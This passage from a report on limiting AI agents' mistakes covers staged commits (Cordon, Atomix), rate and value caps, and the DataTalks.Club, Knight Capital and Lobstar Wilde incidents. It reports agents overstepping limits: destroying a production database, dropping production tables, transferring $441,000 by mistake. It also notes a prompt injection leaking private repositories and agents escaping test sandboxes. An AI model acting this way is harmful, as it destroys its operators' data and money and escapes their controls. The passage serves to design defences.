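Keeping deleted data can also conflict with privacy duties. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in many cases require a company to erase their data without undue delay, and the company normally has a month to respond. A 48-hour wait fits within that month, but Railway keeps monthly backups for 89 days, so a person's record can remain in a backup long after the company has removed it from the live database. Protecting copies from deletion makes it harder for the company to erase that record everywhere.

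### DataTalks.Club: a deletion the owner agreed to

Two months before the PocketOS incident, an agent deleted the production system that ran the courses at DataTalks.Club, a community for people who work with data. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, blames himself. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (published as alexeyondata), describes a series of shortcuts that each seemed reasonable.

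Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. A state file lists the resources Terraform manages, and the "destroy" command deletes everything on that list. When setting up a second website, he added it to the same Terraform project to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although his agent, Claude Code, advised him to keep the two separate.

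On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was working on a new computer that did not have the state file, so Terraform treated the existing system as missing and began to build another one. He stopped the run when he saw the long list of new resources, but Terraform had already created some of them. He later explained in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he had let the agent run without permission checks.

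Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and fetched the old state file from his previous computer. The agent unpacked that file over the new one, and he did not notice. When the agent then suggested "terraform destroy" as a simpler way to finish the clean-up, he thought it made sense. The state file now listed the production system, so the command deleted the database, its automatic snapshots, the servers and the network around them. The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

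Grigorev's consent did not protect him, because he thought the command applied to the duplicates. Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for confirmation, but this command ran with automatic approval. An approval gate would have protected him only if it had shown him that list and he had read it.

He upgraded his support plan with Amazon Web Services (AWS), his cloud provider, adding about 10 per cent to his bill. AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The course answers table alone had 1,943,200 rows.

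Grigorev now keeps backups that are independent of both the database and Terraform. Every night a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query to check that it works. He moved the state file to shared storage and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, though he notes that someone can switch this protection off from the command line. In his first account, he wrote that he had also taken away the agent's permission to run commands, so that he reviews each Terraform plan and runs it himself.

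He said in the later interview that he had put the new website in its own Terraform project. He had decided against separate AWS accounts for development and production, and against a formal approval process in which he would only be approving his own requests, because both seemed excessive for one person. He said that for anything serious, the agent should have no access to production.

### Copies beyond the agent's reach

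Both incidents caused an outage rather than permanent data loss because the agent could not delete one copy of the data. Without that copy, PocketOS would have had to rebuild three months of bookings from payment records and emails, and Grigorev expected to lose the data from older courses permanently. Neither customer had arranged for the copy. In each case it belonged to the provider, and the customer needed the provider's staff to get the data back.

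The backups they had counted on were too closely tied to the original data. Railway's *Backups* still lists among its caveats that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Each backup stores only the data that differs from the volume and from other backups, which keeps the cost down but does not give the customer an independent copy.

The producers of the Swedish version of the television competition *The Challenge* could not recover their data this way. In October 2026, an agent with access to the production server reportedly deleted the finished season weeks before its release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the backup system had failed, so they had to edit the whole season again from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error rather than AI, but a working backup would have saved the edit whichever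 was at fault.

A provider's copy also offers little protection against the provider's own mistakes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion fund. Copies in another Google region did not help, and the fund recovered because it had a backup with a different company. In May 2026, less than a month after Railway rescued PocketOS, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline. Companies that depend on their data need at least one copy that neither their agent nor their main provider can delete.

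### Production access with approvals off

An agent can also have dangerous access for a long time without causing any harm. In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) describe three developers on one team who had turned off their agents' approval prompts because routine confirmations slowed them down. Their development environments also contained credentials that could reach production databases.

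While debugging, two of the agents ran DROP TABLE, a command that deletes a whole table, against production systems. The developers had just made both tables for temporary use and planned to rebuild them, so the company lost no data. It did not treat the deletions as security incidents, because the developers had authorised the work. But nothing in the system distinguished a temporary table from one full of customer records, so important tables were safe only because the agents chose the right targets.

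The account is anonymised, its records are confidential, and its authors work for a security company, Bluebear Security. They acknowledge that it cannot show how common such arrangements are. The account fits Rasmussen's concern that people can lose a safety margin without noticing, since the team could point to faster agents and two successful clean-ups as results of its choice.

Salomon and colleagues recommend that companies record the arrangement itself as a vulnerability, with an owner and a review date, instead of judging each command after it runs. For this team, they would make production access read-only by default, grant temporary write access when a task needs it, and require separate approval before an agent changes or deletes a production table. They would close the record only after testing that every affected agent obeys the new limits. The developers had turned off prompts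 that interrupted routine work, so they are more likely to accept one that appears only when an agent is about to change production.

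## Cordon: holding an agent's actions until a whole task is checked

Railway's 48-hour delay protects against one action, the deletion of a volume. An agent's task usually contains many actions, and undoing just one can leave the task half done. Databases solved a version of this problem decades ago by treating a group of changes as a single unit. In *Cordon* (2026), Chen, Dong and colleagues apply this idea to agents. Their system, also named Cordon, lets an agent work through a whole task but keeps its file changes private and its messages unsent until a program has checked everything together.

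### Transactions and compensation

A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Suppose a bank moves $100 between two accounts. If the database crashes after subtracting the $100 from one balance but before adding it to the other, the money disappears. With a transaction, the bank's program makes both changes and then asks the database to commit, which makes them permanent. If something goes wrong before the commit, the program or the database aborts the transaction, and the database rolls back to the earlier balances. Other programs normally see the old balances until the commit.

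This works because the database controls everything that the transaction changes, but no single system controls everything that an agent changes. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) divides what an agent changes into three parts: the agent's own context and local files, the plan kept by the program that coordinates the agents, and external systems such as code repositories and web services. Software can restore earlier versions of the first two. Changes to an external system may be visible to other people immediately, and the coordinating program has no general way to undo them.

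Agents also behave less predictably than the programs that databases usually serve. A database can repeat a failed transaction exactly, but an agent that starts again may choose different steps. Sun, Wang and Li (2026) add in *Agentic Transaction* that agents discover which files and services they need as they work, so nobody can list the possible conflicts in advance. Mraz and colleagues observed such conflicts when they split a programming task among several agents. Running parts of the task in parallel cut the time by about 40 per cent, but some agents relied on code that another had removed, and some overwrote each other's work. A plan that accounted for these dependencies succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as doing the steps one by one.

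For external systems, the usual substitute for rollback is compensation. In a saga, a scheme from 1987, a programmer splits a long job into small transactions and writes an operation to offset each one. If the job fails partway, the software runs the offsetting operations for the completed steps. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this to agents by keeping a log of their tool calls.

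Compensation is weaker than rollback in three ways, according to *AtomicFaaS* (2026), which describes a similar system for cloud programs. Other people can see the original effect until the compensation runs. Some effects, such as a sent email, have no compensation. And a compensation produces a state roughly equivalent to the original, with no guarantee that it is correct.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, so the agent cancels the trip. The hotel gives a refund but the airline doesn't, so the user loses €900 even though every tool did what the agent asked.

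An unknown outcome is harder still to handle. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the connection fails before a confirmation arrives. If the agent pays again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the payment went through, the invoice may remain unpaid, and if it asks for a refund, it may receive money for a payment that never happened. Databases in a shared transaction have a recovery procedure for resolving unknown outcomes, but an outside service may offer none. The service can help by accepting a unique identifier with each payment, so that it recognises a repeated request and charges only once.

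Even a compensation that works can come too late. If an agent sends a supplier an order and then withdraws it, the supplier may already have acted on the order.

### Which actions can be undone

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes.

| Class | What it takes to undo the action | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Nothing | Reading a file, querying a database |
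| Reversible | An opposite action that restores the exact earlier state | Creating a file, setting a flag |
| Compensable | A second action that leaves an acceptable state, at some cost | Booking a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | Settling a financial transaction, deleting the only copy of some data |

The Cordon paper concludes that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility". A better model or planner cannot recall an email that has arrived. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it means that to make mistakes easier to undo, a company has to change the agent's tools or move the irreversible steps to the end of the task.

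The boundaries between the classes are less clear than they look in the table. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, while *AtomicFaaS* counts it as irreversible. A correction can fix the wrong time for a meeting but not a leaked password, so the class depends on the email's content as well as the tool that sent it.

Developers have nevertheless begun to label tools. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets a tool's provider indicate, through four hints, whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems. By default, a tool without hints is treated as risky in all four respects. None of the hints covers whether an action can be undone. The Model Context Protocol project (2026)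 warns that hints from an untrusted provider cannot be relied on, since a tool labelled read-only could still delete files.

Trofimov and Novikov examined the hints on 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry. Providers use them widely, but the hints cannot fully express any of the properties an agent needs to recover safely, such as a way to find out whether a payment went through.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose more detailed labels. They add a fifth class for actions that are hard to recover from because recovery needs another person or an outside process. They labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP providers, putting 333 in the no-change class and 115 in the irreversible class. Translating the hints into the five classes gave a different label from theirs for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints. The hints cannot express the compensable class.

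The new labels are drafts too. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, Sufi's ratings matched only 75 and were more severe than another 67. This suggests that the class depends heavily on assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change. The comparison doesn't measure accuracy, because most of Sufi's ratings were AI suggestions approved in batches.

Waghmare and Sufi also found that a successful undo can erase changes made after the one being undone. Undoing a change is therefore much safer before anyone else has built on it. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both changes in all four versions of the test. A more careful method, which compared the saved copy with both sets of changes, removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the other writer had changed the same line, this method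 left the file as it was for someone to resolve. In a similar database test, removing a table that the agent had created also erased a row added later, even though the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

### The shadow copy and the outbox

Cordon hides an agent's changes until the end of the task so that other people cannot build on them before then. It opens a transaction when the task starts, intercepts each proposed action before it runs, and handles the action according to where its effect would occur.

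Cordon saves the agent's changes to local files in a shadow copy. When the agent reads a file it has changed, it sees its own version, while everyone else still sees the original. The effects of a command are harder to predict, so Cordon copies the working directory, runs the command on the copy in a sandbox that blocks network access by default, and records which files changed.

Actions that affect the outside world, such as sending a message or updating an online service, go into an outbox. Each entry contains the destination, the content and a key that helps prevent duplicate sending. Cordon also records the lineage of each result, meaning the earlier results that contributed to it.

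Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that investigates an outage. The agent reads the application's logs, which contain an API key. It runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note about the repair, and prepares a message for the engineers' channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. Engineers do all of this routinely, and a check of the Slack call alone would find an ordinary message to colleagues. A filter searching for the key's exact text could also fail if the summary contained the key in encoded form.

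Cordon's lineage record connects the log to the summary and the summary to the message. Because the log contained a secret, Cordon treats the summary as derived from a secret, even if the key no longer appears in it word for word. It checks whether the agent has authority to send such material to that channel. If the agent doesn't, Cordon cancels the message and discards the repair note, which so far exists only in the shadow copy. It can instead hold the message and ask a person to approve it.

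More generally, a defence cannot reliably stop a harmful task and allow a harmless one if it receives the same information about both. A check on individual calls receives the same Slack request whether the summary came from a harmless log or a secret one, so it also needs the task's history.

Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a task as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

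where T is the transaction, E is its set of external effects, and W and D are its local writes and deletions. The arrow means that Cordon may commit only if everything to its right is true, and ∧ means "and". The transaction must satisfy the current constraints, every external effect must still be in the outbox, and Cordon must still be able to restore every local file.

The constraints at time t are C_t = (I_t, A_t, P_t), where I_t is the user's intent, A_t the agent's authority and P_t the system's policy. Because these can change during a task, an agent that loses a permission halfway through cannot rely on it at the end. Two of the rules for a valid transaction are that no secret may flow to an unauthorised destination and that an approval covers only one action, one destination and a limited time.

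When a task passes, Cordon first records what it is about to do, so that it can finish or roll back after a crash. It then moves the approved files into the real workspace together and releases the messages separately. If Cordon crashes while sending a message, it resends the message only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Otherwise, it records the uncertainty for someone to resolve.

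### The 45 risky workflows

To test Cordon, Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks that would each cause harm if nothing intervened. They combined nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk:

- changing a sensitive file directly
- changing one through a command
- sending out a secret from the session
- using a command to upload material derived from a secret
- deleting many files at once

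In one task, an agent working on a checkout fault read a setup note and ran a helper command that looked routine. The command added data to the configuration of SSH, the program that controls remote logins. Cordon ran the command on its copy, found the change and blocked it. In another task, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted more files than the policy allowed.

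Without protection, the agent committed the harmful effect in all 45 tasks. Adapters modelled on the existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected the other 5 only after the harm. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems because Chen and colleagues designed both the system and the tasks. They chose risks that become visible when a program checks several steps together, as Cordon does. The adapters are also simplified versions of existing defences, and each task tested only one kind, whereas a company might use several together. The results show that the mechanism works on the problem it was built for, but not how often it would prevent harm in a company's daily work.

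Cordon can also stop an action to ask a person about it. In the timed runs, it produced between 36 and 45 approval requests for the 45 tasks. A reviewer who approved everything would let the harmful actions through, so approval fatigue is still a problem. But the reviewer has better information, because each request includes the history behind the action.

Excluding approval waits, tasks took 24.6 to 27.9 per cent less time with Cordon than without it, mostly because Cordon ended some harmful tasks early. Harmless tasks run to the end, so they would not get this saving. They would probably take longer with Cordon, because its own work took up 22 to 23 per cent of the time in these runs.

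Including approval waits, the average task took 31.4 seconds with Cordon when the reviewer approved everything, about 23 per cent longer than the 25.6 seconds it took without Cordon. When the reviewer rejected every risky action, the average was 23.6 seconds. These figures imply that approvals added only 12 or 13 seconds to a task, much less than a busy reviewer might add.

In 15 trials based on five scripted failures, Cordon rolled back the agent's changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could resume every time. The most thorough alternative, based on the version control program Git, took 21.74 milliseconds and allowed the task to resume in 12 of the 15 trials. Git did not restore changed file permissions. All of the changes were local, so the trials did not measure how long it would take to correct a message that had already been sent.

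Cordon did not noticeably reduce the agent's success on ordinary tasks. On part of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, the agent succeeded in 90 per cent of cases with Cordon and 87.5 per cent without it. On part of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it succeeded every time either way. Neither result shows how often Cordon would block a harmless message because the agent had read a secret earlier. If engineers often got such false alarms while fixing an outage, they would have a strong reason to exempt the logs from the check.

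All the tests used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a research prototype. Cordon covers only actions that pass through it and that it can observe. If a tool cannot describe its effects, Cordon either rejects it or records it as a breach of its boundary. Cordon also cannot undo anything it has already released.

### Atomix and AgentRewind

Holding every external action until the end is a problem for tasks where the next step depends on a reply. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an agent negotiating for a user cannot learn the other side's reaction without sending an offer. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by holding only irreversible actions.

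In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the reservations immediately, so the agent receives real confirmations, but it holds the email and tells the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. The user may still have to pay a cancellation fee, and the hotel sees a booking that soon disappears.

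Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate with 500 attempts to send a message from a task that would fail or be cancelled. Atomix blocked all of them, while a system that relied only on compensation let 400 through. Both delivered all 500 messages that were supposed to be sent. Two other established methods also blocked every invalid message, but they needed more code for each tool.

The result depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the messages, Atomix let out 300 of the 500. Mislabelling is a likely way for this protection to erode, because a developer who wants an immediate reply from a tool could get one by labelling its action as reversible.

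Atomix and Cordon also check different things. Atomix determines when an action can safely become final, for example after checking that no other agent has changed the same booking. An optional extra check judges whether the action's content is acceptable. Cordon examines the content's history but, as Trofimov and Novikov note, each of its transactions covers a single task, so it does less about conflicts between tasks.

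Neither can guarantee that two external actions happen together. If a task ends with two emails, the first may already have gone out when the second fails. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that software on the agent's side cannot solve this alone, because the outside services would have to take part in the transaction. Mraz and colleagues want these services to offer provisional changes that an agent can later confirm or withdraw. A soft delete already works somewhat like this for one operation.

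Other systems restore only what is under their direct control. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and working files after each step. When the agent gets stuck, it can return to an earlier point and try again with a summary of what went wrong. This raised the success rate on 82 long engineering tasks for both models tested. AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services, so it could not have reversed the deletion at PocketOS.

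Research on agents has mostly neglected this kind of recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works about agents that keep memories, permissions or other records between tasks. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 offered any form of rollback, the rarest capability in the survey. Some of those 27 only correct the agent's own memory, so the ability to undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment, is rarer still.

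### Staged writes at GitHub

There is no published evidence that anyone uses Cordon or Atomix in production. Chen and colleagues connected Cordon to a commercial agent program for their tests but do not report that the program's customers used Cordon.

The closest released product is GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents on jobs such as correcting documentation and writing tests. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent can read from GitHub but can only place its proposed changes in a buffer. After the agent finishes, ordinary code removes the kinds of change that the workflow's author has not allowed, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and strips out secrets and other unwanted content. Separate jobs with write permission then make the remaining changes. InfoQ (2026) also describes the check as happening before anything is committed.

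This design has the same basic structure as Cordon's outbox. It also keeps the write credential away from the agent, so unlike the agent at PocketOS, the agent should have no key that would let it bypass the check. However, GitHub does not describe a lineage check. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* reports that in July 2026 the security company Noma Security showed that a public issue could steer one of these workflows into posting material from private repositories in a public comment. Cordon's record of sources is meant to catch this kind of flow, in which the agent is allowed to read the data and to post a comment, but not to post that data in the comment.

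Staging also doesn't guarantee that a person will look at the result. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that authors can configure some workflows to publish content or merge code automatically. An author in a hurry cannot easily give the agent direct write access, but can raise the limits or let its changes merge without review.

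## Knight Capital and agent payments: limits on rate and value

Staging doesn't suit actions that must reach the outside world immediately, such as orders to buy shares. Securities firms have let software place such orders for decades and rely on limits to contain its mistakes. On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital, whose trades made up about a tenth of the market in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because its software traded for about 45 minutes without an effective limit.

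### Knight's faulty deployment

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight sent orders to exchanges through a program called SMARS, which split each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. Knight wrote new SMARS code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code also reused Power Peg's flag, the yes-or-no setting on an order that had once switched the function on.

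Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the omission.

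When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. SMARS turned 212 parent orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

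Knight could have caught the mistake earlier. From 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw the positions growing, but SMARS kept trading while the engineers looked for the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

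The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit on its positions, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could block an order. Its monitoring program needed a person to watch it, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The final positions totaled $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second on average. An automatic stop at $2 million could have ended the incident within seconds, before anyone understood it. The account also held positions from other sources, so such a stop might sometimes have interrupted legitimate trading. But one trading group at Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies.

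### The market access rule and trading halts

The SEC had required such a stop before Knight's failure. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, covers any broker that can trade directly on an exchange (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). The SEC (2010) was concerned mainly about brokers that gave customers direct access to exchanges, but the rule also applies when brokers trade with their own money.

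A broker must have controls reasonably designed to block an order before it reaches the market if the order would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset total credit or capital limit, or if it looks like a mistake because of its price or size or because it duplicates another order. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

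Knight's earlier reviews mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They did not cover what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks generated prices from leftover test data. It fixed that problem without checking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

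Trading halts work at the exchange rather than the broker. US exchanges now pause a stock for five minutes when its price reaches the edge of a moving band and stays there. They usually stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. Halts give everyone time to understand a sudden move, but they respond to prices, so a firm can build up a ruinous position without triggering one. Knight had unwanted positions in 154 stocks. Only 37 of these moved by over 10 per cent with Knight's trades making up more than half the volume.

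### How the limits fared under competition for speed

Trading firms compete on speed, and every check takes time. Markets Media describes a "delicate balancing act" for hedge funds, which need thorough checks that don't slow their orders. The rule probably reduces the pressure to drop checks, since no broker can legally gain an advantage by doing so. In later enforcement cases, the brokers had kept their limits but set them too high to be useful.

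Merrill Lynch allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the firm disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Two of its mistaken orders briefly drove a company's share price down 99 per cent. The limit for some trading strategies was 25 million shares, which Merrill cut to 50,000 after the investigation began. So large a cut suggests that the old limit had little to do with the firm's normal trading.

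At Citigroup in London, several kinds of limit acted on the same mistake. On 2 May 2022 a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units, creating an order worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, reports that the order system displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* adds that 65 of these were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all.

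The hard blocks stopped $248 billion. The trader then clicked "OK" on a confirmation showing the remaining total, about $196 billion. Further checks stopped another $7 billion, and the rest went to an algorithm that spread the sales over the day. The trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1 per cent of what the algorithm had received. The slow schedule helped limit the sales, as did other controls that suspended orders worth $163 billion. Citigroup lost $48 million. The monitoring team sent its first email about the incident 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

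A hard block on the total value would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. When markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic, Citigroup had also raised the limit on a control that suspends live orders, and had not reviewed it since. According to the FCA, the two UK regulators fined the firm more than £61 million in total.

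These cases come from regulators' investigations of failures, so they can't show how often limits prevented a loss. But they are evidence that a legally required check can stay in place for years without being set at a useful level.

### Token buckets

A common way to limit an agent's rate of action is a token bucket. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r new ones per unit of time until it is full. Each action uses one token, and when the bucket is empty, the action has to wait or the system refuses it. An agent can start with at most b tokens and can gain at most rt more during a time t, so the number of actions N(t) that pass satisfies

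N(t) ≤ b + rt

The capacity b determines how large a sudden burst can be, and the refill rate r determines the long-run average.

Suppose a shop's agent pays $20 refunds, and a bug makes it repeat the same call ten times a second. The bucket holds 10 tokens and gains one a minute. If the engineer needs half an hour to find and stop the loop, the agent sends at most 10 + 30 = 40 refunds, costing $800. Without the bucket, it would send 18,000 refunds, costing $360,000. The limit also delays legitimate refunds. If 50 customers are due refunds at the same moment, the last one waits 40 minutes.

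An agent could read the wrong field and refund $360,000 instead of $20 in a single call. The bucket is full, so the call uses one token and the refund goes through. Changing b or r can't prevent this, because any setting that allows a single call allows this one. The deletion at PocketOS was also a single call, so a rate limit would not have prevented it either.

A limit on the value of each refund closes this gap. If no refund may exceed v, the agent can pay out at most v(b + rt) in time t. With a $50 cap and the same bucket, the half-hour loss cannot exceed $2,000. The company needs both limits, because without a rate limit the agent could issue any number of refunds within the cap.

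The tokens can also stand for money. A bucket that holds $200 and gains $20 a minute would block any single refund above $200 and limit total refunds over half an hour to $800. Simpler versions cap the total over a period. For example, the plugin described in *datasette-llm-limits 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026) can limit each user of a database tool to $1 of language model use in any 24 hours.

The limit should also apply to a quantity that distinguishes a fault from normal work. SMARS legitimately handled at least 1 per cent of trading in listed US shares, so a rate limit loose enough for a busy day might still have allowed much of the damage. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it, which would have exposed the repeated orders however fast the program normally ran.

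### The wallet transfer

An agent made a mistake of the single-payment kind in February 2026. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given an agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000, along with accounts for trading and social media. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he had instructed it to make no mistakes. Strangers created a cryptocurrency in its name and gave it 5 per cent of the supply, about 52 million tokens. (These tokens are units of currency, unrelated to those in a token bucket.)

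The agent developed a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the tokens and giving them to people who begged for money online. Then its session crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded 200 characters. Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, says he started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent picked up the habit again but did not learn that it already owned the 52 million tokens.

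A stranger then asked for about $320, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of tokens, checked its balance, mistook all 52 million tokens there for the new purchase, and sent them all. They were worth about $441,000 at the market price. The recipient reportedly sold them within about 15 minutes for about $40,000, so the $441,000 figure overstates what the wallet could have raised in a quick sale.

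ROGUE-AI, the system that rebuilds reported incidents offline, simulated this transfer with a different cause, a token amount in the wrong unit. None of the five current models made the mistake in the main runs, and GPT-5.6-luna also avoided it in 60 repeat sessions. Wang and colleagues reproduced it only with Llama-3.1-8B, an older and weaker model. They conclude that current models no longer make the reported mistake.

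That conclusion holds for the unit error they tested. According to Pash, the units were correct but the agent had lost a fact about its own wallet, so the result does not show that a current model would avoid that mistake. Better models do not remove the general need for limits either. In 19 other rebuilds, the reported cause was a missing confirmation or limit, and the five models caused harm in 29 to 44 per cent of those incident sessions, compared with at most 3 per cent of the control sessions.

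### Caps, payee lists and delays

A cap of $500 per transfer would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's mistake whatever its cause, and would still have allowed the usual gifts. The wallet or payment provider has to enforce the cap, not the agent. For a volatile cryptocurrency, the cap also needs a reliable price, because a fixed limit in tokens may allow ten times as much money within days.

A payee list restricts who can receive money. It suits a company that pays the same suppliers every month, and it blocks a payment to an attacker's account even when the amount looks normal. It would also have blocked all the gifts from Pash's agent, because they went to strangers. It also doesn't prevent overpayments to an approved supplier.

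Delaying a payment gives a person time to cancel it. Blockchain transfers are generally final, so the delay has to come before the money moves. The delay also needs a notification that somebody will read, unlike Knight's 97 emails. A company could delay only payments that are large or go to new recipients, so that routine ones still go through at once.

Payment companies have built caps and payee restrictions into schemes for agents. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe launched in September 2025, the agent gives a shop a payment token that works for one merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced the same month, lets a user sign a digital mandate in advance with conditions such as a price limit. Both designs attach the limit to the permission to pay, but they still rely on the user to choose a sensible amount. A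 user can approve the wrong amount even when it is on screen, as the Citigroup trader did with $196 billion.

### Who can raise a limit

At Morgan Stanley, the people who could raise a customer's limit sat near the people who wanted it raised. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2014), the firm gave Rochdale Securities, a smaller broker that traded through it, a daily limit of $200 million when Rochdale was a new customer. It did not tailor the limit to Rochdale's business.

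On 25 October 2012, less than three months after Knight's failure, a Rochdale employee began buying Apple shares through Morgan Stanley and eventually bought about $525 million worth. Morgan Stanley raised Rochdale's limit to $500 million at 12:39 and to $750 million at 15:23. The employee had not asked for either increase and did not know that the limit was near. Morgan Stanley's account representative asked a supervisor for a higher limit after confirming that the orders were not typing errors. A second supervisor had to confirm each change, but the firm had no written criteria for the decision, and the recorded reason, chosen from a menu, was "trading style".

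The orders were fraudulent. A customer had supposedly authorised 1,625 shares, but the employee bought 1,625,000 through Morgan Stanley and elsewhere, hoping to share the profit. Rochdale lost about $5.3 million and later closed. The orders set off 20 soft alerts, but Morgan Stanley's staff released every order within seconds. One supervisor who confirmed the increases thought the limits existed mainly to catch typing errors, which may explain why the representative's question seemed enough.

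Morgan Stanley had changed Rochdale's daily limit on five earlier dates, and it produced no record of ever refusing an increase when a customer's order exceeded the limit. This is one customer of one firm, but it suggests that when a limit is too low for ordinary business, staff raise it so often that increases become routine, and they then raise it for the order it should have stopped. Merrill's limits caused no such interruptions because they were too high to have any practical effect.

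In April 2012 Morgan Stanley raised Rochdale's limit to $500 million and returned it to $200 million the next day, whereas Citigroup's pandemic increase was still in place two years later. An agent's owner could make every limit increase expire automatically, so that keeping it requires a new decision.

The owner also has to decide who may approve an increase. The agent should not be able to approve one, and in a company the person waiting for the payment should not be the only approver. Pash had nobody else to ask. For weeks he had kept his agent away from money and from other people, then stopped because "harmless is boring and I got bored". Someone with no second approver could ask the wallet provider to delay any increase by a day but apply reductions immediately.

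## Sandboxes at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

A spending cap limits what an agent can do to a system it can reach, while a sandbox prevents it from reaching most systems, so nobody has to guess in advance how large a mistake might be. This works only if the sandbox blocks the access its owners think it blocks. In 2026, agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached other organisations' live systems from test environments that should have been isolated.

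### Files, processes, networks and credentials

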